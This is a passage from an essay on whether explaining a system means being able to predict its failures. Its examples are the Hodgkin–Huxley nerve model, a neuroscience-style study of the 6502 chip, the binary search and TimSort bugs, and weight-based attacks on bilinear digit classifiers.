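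The largest gap was that Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what let the ions through. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that they never referred in any of these papers to ion channels, which are membrane proteins with a pore that lets particular ions pass. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* recounts that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used a technique called the patch clamp to confirm in 1976 that ion channels exist, and that Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel in 1998.

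This discovery filled a gap without contradicting the claim that the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium changes with voltage. An explanation is incomplete if people can add what is missing without withdrawing any of its claims, and wrong if they have to withdraw one. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse*, a discussion of the model's status, makes a similar distinction between accurate (nearly free from error) and complete (missing no necessary part).

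Hodgkin and Huxley had already withdrawn a suggestion they made with Bernard Katz in 1949, that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a carrier molecule with a large negative charge. The idea agreed reasonably well with the currents measured shortly after a change of voltage. But the negative carriers would have to move inwards before they could bring in any sodium, and this movement would produce a large outward current, which was absent from the clamp records. Hodgkin and Huxley could refute the idea by working out what else it implied about an ordinary experiment, without looking for an exotic stimulus.

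Later researchers found errors in the 1952 equations too. The equations imply that an axon under a steady current will fire repeatedly. *Ion Channel Density Regulates Switches between Regular and Fast Spiking in Soma* calculates that, with the original values, this firing starts at about 52 impulses per second. But *Axonal excitability revisited* (Clay, 2005) reports that the real axon fires only once, however strong or long the current is. A squid startled by a flash of light needs only one impulse to contract its body and jet away.

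Passing a steady current through an isolated squid axon for a few hundredths of a second is well within the scope Hodgkin and Huxley stated, so their equations are wrong about this case, just as TeGenero's account was wrong about people. Clay attributes most of the discrepancy to a sodium current that Hodgkin and Huxley seem to have overestimated by a factor of two. When he reduces that current and revises the description of potassium, the model fires once, as the axon does.

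The description of the gates is also wrong, but this hardly affects the impulse. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) reports that Kenneth Cole and John Moore's experiments were the first independent confirmation of the equations, and that n⁶ fitted their data best. Clay calculated impulses with n⁴, n⁶ and even n²⁵, adjusting the rates each time, and could barely tell them apart. Later experimenters measured the tiny currents that the gates produce as they move, and these currents are inconsistent with independent particles, whatever power of n is used. Real sodium channels also usually open before they inactivate, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley treated the two processes as independent, but correcting this makes little difference to the impulse.

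So the equations match the axon's behaviour much better than they match the steps by which its channels produce it. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the model has a good deal of behavioural faithfulness and less explanatory faithfulness. Hodgkin and Huxley had warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the mechanism they had tentatively imagined, since they thought equations of a very different form would probably have done equally well. They claimed only that fairly simple changes in permeability were enough to explain what they had observed, and that claim has held up much better than the particles they had imagined.

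It is not always obvious whether an omission makes an account incomplete or wrong. *Spark or Sound* describes a continuing dispute about the physical nature of the nerve impulse, which has mechanical effects as well as electrical ones. If a slight movement of the membrane merely accompanies the electrical change, an account that leaves it out is incomplete. If the impulse is a mechanical wave and the electrical change is a by-product, the standard account gets the cause wrong. Few physiologists seem to believe the impulse is a mechanical wave, but predicting the voltage correctly doesn't rule it out.

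### A pulse that stops the firing

In the late 1970s, researchers tested the equations in a way that resembles the adversarial standard. The equations imply that when an axon is firing repeatedly under a steady current, one brief pulse of the right size and timing can stop the firing, even though the current continues.

A pendulum clock behaves in much the same way. After a good push, the pendulum keeps swinging because the mechanism replaces the energy it loses. If it is hanging still, the motion from a small nudge soon dies away. The pendulum can therefore either keep swinging or stay still, and a tap of the right strength at the right point in its swing can stop it.

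With the 1952 values, the equations have this property for steady currents between about 6.3 and 9.8 microamperes per square centimetre of membrane. Below that range the axon settles to rest, and just above it the axon always ends up firing. Four numbers, V, m, h and n, describe the axon's condition at each moment. Within the range, they repeat the same cycle of values during repeated firing, but if they get close enough to a resting point, they spiral into it and stay there. A very brief pulse shifts V but leaves the other three almost unchanged, so it can stop the firing only when m, h and n have values from which some jump in V will bring all four close enough to the resting point.

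In 1979, Eric Best mapped these pulses in the *Biophysical Journal*. With the equations in a state of repeated firing, he suddenly changed the voltage by different amounts at different points in the cycle and calculated what followed. Most changes only shifted the timing of later impulses, but firing did not resume after changes in a region of sizes and timings that he called the null space. Gupta, Karmeshu and Singh describe the same two outcomes in more recent calculations in *Phase resetting of in-phase synchronized Hodgkin-Huxley dynamics under voltage perturbation*.

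Rita Guttman, Stephen Lewis and John Rinzel tried it on squid axons in 1980. These axons do not ordinarily keep firing, so the researchers made them more excitable by bathing them in seawater with little calcium. They used an electrode that kept the whole stretch of membrane at the same voltage, and applied a steady current just strong enough to produce repeated firing. Then they added a brief pulse. A pulse of the right size and timing stopped the firing, while other pulses did not. When the firing stopped, the voltage wobbled less and less and settled at a steady level with the current still on. Pulses in either direction could do this, as the equations imply.

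This is a strong result because an experimenter who tried pulses without any theory might have stopped an axon by luck, but would have had little reason to expect it or to know when to apply the pulse. Observing ordinary impulses could not have revealed it either, since an axon that is firing regularly shows no sign that it could also rest under the same current.

Still, the agreement was qualitative, and the low calcium limits what it can show about normal axons. Guttman (1970), in *Oscillation and Repetitive Firing in Squid Axons*, had already compared real axons in low calcium with calculated ones. In both, the pause was longer after a full impulse than after a small oscillation. But the real axons sometimes mixed impulses and small oscillations in a single train, so that every second, third or fourth response was an impulse, which the equations did not predict. The stopping pulse is also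 weak evidence for the exact form of the equations, because any equations that allow both rest and repeated firing under the same current could imply something similar.

Hodgkin and Huxley received the Nobel Prize in 1963, 17 years before Guttman, Lewis and Rinzel published their experiment, so physiologists had not treated such a test as a condition for accepting the explanation. They seem to have been right, because by then the model had predicted impulses from separate measurements and other researchers had repeated the essential experiments. If the pulse had failed to stop the firing, physiologists would probably have revised the equations and kept the account of sodium and potassium, as Clay did when the prediction about steady current failed.

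But the test was more than a bonus, because it showed that people had not fully understood their own explanation. The null space had been in the equations since 1952, and anyone who had them could have calculated the effect of any given pulse. Yet nobody noticed that some pulses would silence the axon until somebody asked the right question. Network researchers have a similar problem when they can compute the output for every input but don't know which inputs to worry about. An adversarial test can show whether people understand what an explanation implies, as well as whether the explanation is true.

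Passing such a test does not guarantee that an explanation is correct, either. The same equations that predicted the surprising pulse wrongly predict how a normal axon behaves in the much more ordinary experiment of applying a steady current.

### Transistors that only one game needs

Few explanations of brains are as precise as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and neuroscientists usually have no known answer to check their explanations against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. A simulation based on this wiring was accurate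 enough to run real games.

The chip's three "behaviours" were starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording asked whether each game could start without it. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, rather than literally removing it, and counted a game as lost if the simulated console never drew its first picture. Neuroscientists ask similar questions when they damage part of a brain, as do network researchers when they ablate part of a network.

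| Games lost when one transistor was stuck on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that were each necessary for just one behaviour might well say that each cell was specialised for that behaviour. By the same reasoning, someone could conclude that the chip has transistors specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the chip has no such transistors.

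The transistors make up simple circuits that any program can use. One of these is an adder, which adds binary numbers one digit at a time and carries a 1 to the next digit when necessary. Suppose *Donkey Kong* has to carry a 1 at a certain digit before it can draw its first picture, and the other two games don't. If a transistor that handles this carry is stuck, only *Donkey Kong* fails. But the transistor does the same job for a spreadsheet that adds the same two numbers. The experiment therefore shows which transistors each game needed while starting up, but not what those transistors do.

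Other methods were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as cells in the visual part of the brain respond to features of a picture. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with that brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence others correctly showed that the registers, where the chip stores numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. These findings were true, but did little to explain how the chip computes.

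The study shows that someone can have complete access to a system, carry out thousands of clean interventions and still come away with a false idea of what its parts do. Network researchers also have this kind of access, so the warning applies directly to them. The study doesn't show that neuroscientists' explanations of brains are wrong. Brains are not built like chips, and Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other. A whole video game is also a very complicated behaviour to begin with. They think the experiment would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation, although isolating a single operation in a brain is extremely difficult.

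Jonas and Kording discuss the standard that people understand a system when they can repair a broken one, which comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Another standard is being able to replace a part with an artificial one that does the same job, as a researcher did with InceptionV1's curve detectors. Someone who believed in *Donkey Kong* transistors would fail both tests. None of the standards they discuss includes constructing inputs that make the chip fail. Repair does require knowledge of failures, but these are failures caused by broken parts, not by unusual inputs.

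### Would a fourth game have been enough?

When a certain transistor is stuck on, *Donkey Kong* does not start, but the other two games do. This claim is true for those three games and that one way of interfering with the chip, though it is very incomplete. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the transistor is there for *Donkey Kong*, which is wrong because a correct account of the adder contradicts it. The second claim would be wrong even if nobody ever ran another program on the chip.

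People can expose this error with ordinary programs. If a transistor served only *Donkey Kong*, a fourth game should start without it, but many of the 186 transistors would probably fail that test. Jonas and Kording tried a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but left it out because it did not reliably produce pictures.

Their counts nevertheless give some idea of what another game can do. Imagine that they had studied only two of the three games and kept the third as a test. There are three ways to choose the pair. On average, they would have found about 257 transistors that only one of the two games needed:

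- (2 × 200) ÷ 3 ≈ 133 that the third game also needed
- (2 × 186) ÷ 3 = 124 that it did not

Testing the third game would therefore have shown that about 52% of the supposedly specialised transistors were not specialised. A fourth game might rule out a smaller share of the remaining 186, since these have already passed one more test, but it would be surprising if it ruled out none. Finding these errors would not require a malicious program or a rare bug. Some circuits that researchers have proposed for language models also failed on ordinary inputs.

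Catching mistakes of this sort therefore does not require the adversarial standard. A researcher who held back one ordinary program and predicted which damaged chips could run it would catch many of these mistakes. In Woodward's terms, the claim holds over such a narrow range that switching to a different game is often enough to fall outside it.

But testing more games would not by itself produce the right explanation. After *Asteroids*, a researcher might start calling some of the parts *Donkey Kong*-and-*Asteroids* transistors, and after a hundred games would have a hundred-column table of which game needs which part. The table would predict well for programs like those already in it. To recognise that some of the parts form an adder, the researcher has to think of adders, and Jonas and Kording say that better theories could most obviously have helped them. The researcher could then write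 two short programs that differ only in whether the addition carries a 1, and check that the damaged chip gets just one of them wrong. This constructed failure would support the explanation because the explanation predicts which program will fail.

Ordinary programs are also a weaker check on the 1,565 transistors whose loss affected none of the three games. Some of these transistors may do nothing important in any program, but others may matter only for operations that the games did not use while starting up. For instance, the 6502 has a special mode for decimal arithmetic that many programs never turn on. To find out whether a transistor matters in that mode, someone has to know or suspect that the mode exists and write a program that uses it.

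## Software engineering: the binary search that failed on very large arrays

A mistake in binary search, one of the best-known short programs, stayed in Java's standard library for about nine years, and a textbook version with the same mistake came with a proof that it was correct. Programmers could read every step of the program in a language whose rules they knew, so their explanations should have been much better than those of someone who studies a chip as if it were a brain and has to guess what its parts are for.

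Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, checking whether the item comes earlier or later, and repeating with the half that could contain it. Each look halves what is left, so searching a billion entries takes at most 30 looks.

In a program, the list is an array, which is a row of numbered slots starting at 0. Two slot numbers, low and high, mark the ends of the stretch that may still contain the target. The program repeats these steps:

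1. Compute mid, the number halfway between low and high, rounded down if necessary.
2. If slot mid contains the target, stop and return mid.
3. If it contains something smaller, set low to mid + 1. If it contains something larger, set high to mid − 1.
4. If low is now greater than high, stop and report that the target is absent.

To find 45 in the array 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 45, 60, the program starts with low at 0 and high at 6. The midpoint, slot 3, contains 20, which is too small, so low becomes 4. The new midpoint, slot 5, contains 45.

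The usual argument that this works relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every round. Here, the invariant is that everything to the left of low is smaller than the target and everything to the right of high is larger. Bertrand Meyer goes through the argument for a slightly different version in Communications of the ACM. At the start, no slots lie outside the stretch, so the invariant is trivially true. Because the array is in order, if the item at mid is too small, so is everything to its left, and the program can safely move low past mid. The same reasoning applies to high. When low passes high, no remaining slot could contain the target. The stretch gets shorter every round, so the program must eventually stop.

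Programmers find the details of binary search surprisingly hard. Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, recounts that the computer scientist Jon Bentley gave professional programmers half an hour to test and fix their own versions, and about 90% still had bugs. A 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks. Many of the mistakes Bentley saw were in the stopping condition, and programmers can often find these by testing their code on arrays with one or two elements.

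### A sum that does not fit

In *Extra, Extra* (2006), Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported a binary search bug that only very large arrays can expose. Bloch had written Java's version of the algorithm and had learned about its difficulties in Bentley's lectures. Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) contains a version that Bentley proved correct and then tested. Both versions compute the midpoint as (low + high) / 2.

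Java stores each slot number in 32 bits, which can represent whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If a sum is too large, it overflows. Java keeps only the last 32 bits, which in this case has the effect of subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose that low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000:

low + high = 2,700,000,000

stored sum = 2,700,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,594,967,296

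mid = −1,594,967,296 ÷ 2 = −797,483,648

No slot has a negative number, so Java stops with an error. In C, the results are unpredictable.

The simplest fix is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000, half the difference is 150,000,000 and mid is 1,350,000,000. No step produces a number greater than high. Bloch also gave a Java fix that keeps the sum but treats its 32 bits as a positive number when halving it.

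Bloch's first attempt at the same trick in C was wrong. The C standard doesn't define the result when adding two signed numbers overflows, so treating the sum as positive afterwards isn't guaranteed to work. *Binary Search*, a programmer's reply to the post, made this objection. Bloch corrected the code in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out the problem.

### Had programmers understood binary search?

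One answer is that before 2006 most programmers understood the algorithm but not its implementation. Repeatedly halving a sorted list is a sound method, but the line of code meant to find the middle sometimes fails. Bentley had written that this line sets the midpoint to the average of the two bounds, rounded down, which is false on a 32-bit machine when the sum of the bounds is too large.

The other answer is that programmers understood both the algorithm and its implementation, but tacitly assumed that integers can be as large as necessary. The old formula is correct in a language where this is true. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed languages that use the machine's limited arithmetic. *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) similarly complained that Bloch had patched the problem but missed its root cause. According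 to *A Survey of Binary Search*, programmers kept debating whether the bug is in the algorithm or the integer type.

Which answer is right depends on the scope of the original claim. Bentley wrote that the first binary search to work for arrays of every size appeared in 1962, and he presumably meant the one in his book to work for every size too. But Bloch says an array of a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s, so one can charitably read Bentley as meaning every size conceivable then. Such a reading is harder with Java, which allows arrays of up to about two billion elements. Anyone who said that Java's version worked on every sorted array was wrong, and would have to withdraw the claim that the line computes an average. The rest of the explanation still holds, including the invariant and the reasons for moving low and high.

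The second answer is still useful because it shows how to find the failures. The old formula works only if low + high is at most 2³¹ − 1. In an array of n elements, the highest slot number is n − 1, so the sum is never more than 2(n − 1), and the formula always works if n is at most 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. If the array has one more element and the program searches for the last element, low and high both reach 2³⁰, and their sum is 2³¹, which is too large by 1.

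So once somebody writes the assumption down, they can use the explanation to identify the kind of input that causes failure and construct one, without searching at random. This meets two of the stricter of the five demands. Random tests on arrays with up to 2³⁰ elements would never have found the failure, because the program is correct for all of them.

A user supplied a failing input in May 2004, two years before Bloch's post. The bug report, OpenJDK (2004), includes a short program that creates an array of 1.1 billion bytes, all 0 except for a 1 in the last slot, and searches for the 1. For five rounds the search moves towards the upper end. In the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999, so the sum is about 18 million too large, and Java crashed trying to read slot −1,064,671,149. The user may have run into the crash before working out its cause, but the explanation alone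 is enough to write such a program. Buchholz gave the exact threshold, 2³⁰ (1<<30 in code), in a duplicate report, *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30*, and suggested a fix, but had not tested it on arrays that large.

Some programmers had known about the danger even earlier. Ruggieri's *On computing the semi-sum of two integers* (2003) is entirely about averaging two integers. Microsoft's *Answers to exercise from Scrollbars Part 11* (2003) explained the overflow and described a DOS game that averaged two memory addresses during a binary search. The game worked under DOS, where the addresses were small. Windows 95 gave it addresses at the high end of the range, so their sum overflowed and the game crashed. The game itself had not changed, but it relied on the addresses being small, an assumption its programmers had probably never noticed.

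Anyone who knew the midpoint formula and Java's overflow rules could have predicted the crash, but most people never combined the two. Similarly, physiologists could have used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to predict that a pulse can stop an axon firing.

The bug is also an example of a failure with no mechanism of its own, the kind for which Casper's argument is weaker. The line that causes the crash on a large array is the same one that finds the midpoint in every successful search by Java's binary search. A complete list of the program's parts and their normal jobs would therefore not reveal the problem unless it also gave the limits within which each part works.

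### The rule that TimSort broke

In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues announced a bug in TimSort, Java's standard program for sorting objects. They found it while trying to prove the program correct. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use TimSort.

TimSort finds runs, which are stretches of an array that are already in order, and merges them into longer ones. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge. A comment in the source code gave the invariant that each run in this list is longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. After adding a run, TimSort is supposed to merge runs until the invariant holds again.

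The rule keeps the list short. Each length must be greater than the sum of the two that follow it, so the lengths grow quickly from the end of the list to the start, and a long list would add up to more than the whole array. Java's programmers relied on this when they gave the list only 40 places for the largest arrays.

But the merging step checks only the last few runs. de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give an example in which TimSort has just added a run of 30:

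120, 80, 25, 20, 30

The run of 25 is shorter than the next two put together, so TimSort merges it with the run of 20:

120, 80, 45, 30

Now 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and 45 is greater than 30, so TimSort stops merging. It does not go back to check the run of 120, which is shorter than 80 + 45.

One violation does no harm, but a carefully chosen series of run lengths can cause enough of them to make the list longer than the programmers had allowed for. An array of 67,108,864 elements can need 41 places in a list that has only 40, which crashes Java. Android had copied an older version with fewer places for medium-sized arrays, so 65,536 elements were enough to crash it.

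People who read the code could easily miss the bug, because the rule is written in a comment and the code appears to enforce it. Testing was unlikely to find it either, since even the smallest array that crashed Java had more than 67 million elements and needed a very particular arrangement of runs. TimSort also normally sorts an array correctly even after breaking the rule, so the bug can't be seen in the output.

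The rule itself fails on much smaller arrays. The five runs in the example contain only 275 elements in total. A tester who sorted such an array and compared the run lengths with the comment would have seen that the comment was false. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation lacked explanatory faithfulness there, even though the program's visible behaviour was correct. The usual explanation of binary search, by contrast, describes every step correctly until the sum overflows. An error in an explanation may therefore be much easier to find by checking intermediate steps than by waiting for a failure, which is encouraging for network researchers because they can record every activation.

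De Gouw and colleagues found the bug while trying to prove that the list could never run out of places, an even stricter task than constructing a failure. The proof required showing that the merging step restored the rule for every run. KeY, the program they used to check their proofs, could not establish this for the fourth run from the end, which the merging step does not check. They then worked out which arrays would trigger the bug, and fixed it by checking one more run. They proved that TimSort does not crash with this fix, but they did not prove that it sorts the array.

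Python, Android and two other projects restored the rule in this way or a similar one. Java's maintainers only enlarged the list, as they had done after an earlier bug report. De Gouw and colleagues objected that this left Java with an algorithm that nobody fully understood, because its correct invariant was unknown. In 2018 other researchers found that Java's version could still fail.

A false explanation does not always lead to a failure. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, by Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, proves that another of Java's sorting programs works, even though a loop invariant written in its source code is false. Someone who believed the invariant would be wrong about how the program works, but nobody could expose the error by constructing an input that makes the program fail. This is a weakness of the adversarial standard, separate from whether the standard is too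 strict.

### Who looks for the rare failures?

Software teams do value some kinds of partial understanding. Programmers who call a library's binary search need to know that the array must be sorted and what the returned number means, but not how the search could crash. Those who maintain it need to know more, but they can correct a wrong stopping condition without thinking about arrays of a billion elements.

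Software engineers use other methods to look for rare failures, and often give the work to other people. Fuzzing tools run a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and record any crashes. Verification tools try to prove that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. Security reviewers consider what an attacker might do, such as sending a server an array designed to crash TimSort. Such an array would hardly ever occur by chance.

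Fuzzers would probably have missed both bugs, because they need to run many inputs and so usually keep them small. Bloch recommends careful design, testing, formal methods, code review and static analysis (checking code without running it), but warns that none is sufficient alone.

Dasdan combined several of these methods in 2026. The work includes more than 9,500 tests of binary search programs and 21 proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dasdan also wrote six deliberately faulty programs to see whether the verifier would detect common mistakes. The Dafny code for the standard version begins by requiring the array to be sorted and its length to fit in a signed 32-bit integer. The program text now includes the size of integers, which was an implicit assumption in Bentley's proof.

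A programmer still has to choose the right thing to check. Dasdan's code asserts that the midpoint, computed with the corrected formula, is no greater than the largest 32-bit number. The old formula would satisfy the same assertion, because Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded and the average of two allowed numbers is always allowed. To catch the old bug, a programmer would have to put the limit on the sum, low + high. KeY similarly has a setting that treats Java's integers as unbounded, which would make the old formula correct. De Gouw and colleagues rejected this setting because a proof that used it would have little practical relevance.

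Once engineers understand a rare failure, they can test for it with few resources. A test by Buchholz in Java's development code imitates a list of more than 2³⁰ entries while storing only a few of them. Teachers may still leave out the assumption that left + right will not overflow. In a passage about rounding, a spring 2025 course reading from Sonoma State University gives (left + right) / 2 as a likely way to compute the midpoint in C and C++. Omitting the assumption is reasonable in a lesson on how the algorithm works, but not in a library that billions of devices use.

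Software engineers do not require every explanation to predict an exploit, but engineering still demands such predictions. For important software, somebody has to look for failures, and the people who explain the code can leave this to others only because others do it. One of Meyer's earlier articles in Communications of the ACM shows how different the two jobs are. Readers had to judge several versions of binary search. They could reject a faulty version with a single failing case, but to accept the last version they needed an argument that it was correct.

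Network researchers can borrow only part of this arrangement. Automated attacks on networks resemble fuzzing, and formal bounds on explanations of language models are the nearest equivalent of verification. But engineers who look for failures start with source code that people wrote for a purpose, often with comments and a specification, whereas a network's weights come with no description of what each part is for. The researcher who explains a circuit may be the only person who knows enough about it to suggest where it could fail, so if that researcher leaves the search to others, they may do it poorly or not at all.

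Researchers can at least write down their assumptions, which would have been most of the work of predicting the binary search failure. This is harder with a network, because they may not know which assumptions matter. Java's integer limit was documented, but researchers usually have to discover the limits of a network's learned mechanisms.

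## A digit classifier attacked from its weights alone

Researchers can make a network's weights easier to read by choosing a simpler design before training. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. From the weights alone, they worked out which pixel patterns raise or lower the score for each digit, then used those patterns to design changes that make the networks misread images. They designed these attacks without further training and without running the networks on any images. This is an early case in which an explanation read off a network's weights met the adversarial standard.

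The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The network gives each image one score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score.

### A layer without switches

In an ordinary layer, each weighted sum goes through a function that often acts like a switch, for example by replacing negative sums with zero. Whether a weight has any effect then depends on all the other inputs to the same sum, which makes the weights hard to interpret. A bilinear layer has no such function. It computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them. If x is the list of pixel values, and W and V are tables of weights, the layer computes:

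g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. One entry of the result is (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are matching rows of W and V. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum in which every term is a number times a product of two pixels. These numbers fit into a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every pixel. The score for a digit is a weighted sum of the layer's entries, so it has a matrix of the same kind, called Q:

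score = xᵀQx = Σ Qij xi xj, summed over all pairs of pixels i and j

The order of two pixels in a product makes no difference, so one can replace Qij and Qji with their average, which makes Q symmetric. Any symmetric matrix splits into patterns at right angles to each other, called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the patterns are e1, e2 and so on, and their eigenvalues are λ1, λ2 and so on, then:

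score = λ1(e1 · x)² + λ2(e2 · x)² + …

Each bracket measures how well the image matches a pattern. The bracket is squared, so an image that matches the pattern's photographic negative counts just as much. A pattern raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. The formula is exactly equivalent to the layer's computation unless a researcher drops some of the patterns.

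An example with two pixels shows how this works. Let w be (3, 1) and v be (1, 3):

score = (3x1 + x2)(x1 + 3x2) = 3x1² + 10x1x2 + 3x2²

Q has 3 in both diagonal places and 5 in the other two. One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and the other is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −2. Putting these into the formula gives:

score = 4(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²

The score rises when both pixels are bright and falls when they differ. An image whose first pixel is 1 and second is 0 scores 4 − 1 = 3. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by 0.2. Adding 0.2 to both follows the first eigenvector and raises the score to 6.84. Adding 0.2 to the first pixel and subtracting it from the second follows the other eigenvector and lowers the score to 2.04. Anyone who has the eigenvectors can tell in advance which change to make.

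The real networks have hundreds of eigenvectors for each digit, but only a few have large eigenvalues. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Pearce and colleagues could discard all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit with almost no loss of accuracy.

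Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a problem with a known answer. Casper had challenged other researchers to find the hidden rule a network used to label digits. The rule was similarity to one particular image of a 1, or to that image's negative. The method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so Pearce's team trained a bilinear one on the same task. Its leading eigenvector was enough to do the task and computed the similarity that the rule used.

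### Masks made by algebra

Pearce and colleagues attacked a network by adding masks, which are fixed patterns of brightness, to images. The leading eigenvector for 3 is the obvious mask for making the network classify other digits as 3, but the eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so this mask could raise the scores for other digits too.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the pattern for a 3 is (1, 0) and the pattern for an 8 is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an image increases its match with the 3 by 1, but also its match with the 8 by 0.6. Adding the mask (1, −0.75) increases the match with the 3 by the same amount and leaves the match with the 8 unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Pearce and colleagues did the equivalent for the top ten positive eigenvectors together, using the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix operation. The resulting mask for 3 doesn't look like a 3, although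 the corresponding eigenvector does.

They tried this on a network they had trained on images with added random noise, which tends to make a network less sensitive to small changes. For comparison, they shuffled each mask's pixels, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. On average, masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 reduced accuracy considerably more than the shuffled masks did. The network also misread more of the other digits as 3s, as the explanation predicted.

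This comparison shows that not every change of the same size does as much harm. It's a fairly weak test, though, because a shuffled mask resembles the random noise the network was exposed to throughout training. A stronger comparison would be the average image of a 3 minus the average of the other digits, which anyone could compute without the weights.

### Pixels that are almost always dark

The other attack was on a network the researchers had trained without noise. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had noticed that the eigenvectors of such networks contain large values near the edge of the image, where ink is rare. They suspected that the network had overfitted to a few odd training images. In the later paper, the researchers made a mask that changed only outer-edge pixels active in less than 1% of images, and it too did more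 harm than random masks.

This weakness would have been hard to find using ordinary images, because when a pixel is 0, every term of xᵀQx that includes it is also 0, so the weights on that pixel could take almost any value without affecting the score. Test accuracy was not a useful warning sign either. In the earlier version, a network without noise got 98.05% of test images right, while one with noise added inside its layers got 98.34%. The conference version of *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports accuracies between 97.2% and 98.1% for five levels of noise in the images. An explanation that ignored the edges would have a small average-case error but a large worst-case error.

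The edge mask seems better evidence of understanding than the mask for 3, even though it is cruder. A program could compute the mask for 3 without anyone looking at the patterns. To make the edge mask, people had to notice that the patterns included pixels that digits seldom reach and infer that brightness there would mislead the network. They named a kind of input that causes failure and then constructed an example, so they met two of the five demands, both among the stricter ones.

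However, an explanation of how this network recognises ordinary digits could leave out the edges of the image and be limited rather than wrong, provided it said that it covered only images with dark edges. The weights at the edges do almost nothing on ordinary images, like the transistors in the 6502 chip that matter only in its decimal mode.

### From digits to larger networks

These attacks worked on networks that researchers had designed to be readable. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, tried something similar on an ordinary digit classifier with switches. They calculated the linear function that best approximates the network, assuming that the pixels of each digit follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as in MNIST. Their explanation therefore used a statistical summary of the data as well as the weights.

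The linear function depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of possible images. When Belrose and Rigg removed the four most important directions from the test images, the network's accuracy fell below 50%. When they removed all ten, it did about as well as guessing, although people could still read the digits. Belrose and Rigg report no comparison with randomly chosen directions, but removing ten random directions would probably make little difference.

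Bilinear layers also work in larger networks. Pearce and colleagues found that small language models with bilinear layers needed about 6% more data, but no more computing time, to match models with a standard design. The explanations are harder to scale. In a network made only of bilinear layers, the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a language model, researchers also need to know which directions in a layer's output are meaningful. They usually find these by running the model on a lot of text, so they are no longer working from the weights alone.

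Later papers have extended the approach. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) compares stacks of bilinear layers through their weights, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses related mathematics to describe the activations of other networks. But a survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), still lists interpretability among the least developed uses of this kind of mathematics. The evidence that people can predict failures from weights comes mainly from small image classifiers.

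### Attacks that need no explanation

The main objection to the adversarial standard as a test of understanding is that a computer can find adversarial inputs for a network that nobody understands. It uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises a chosen score fastest. Anyone with the weights can calculate it automatically. A common method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step along the gradient, trims the total change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats.

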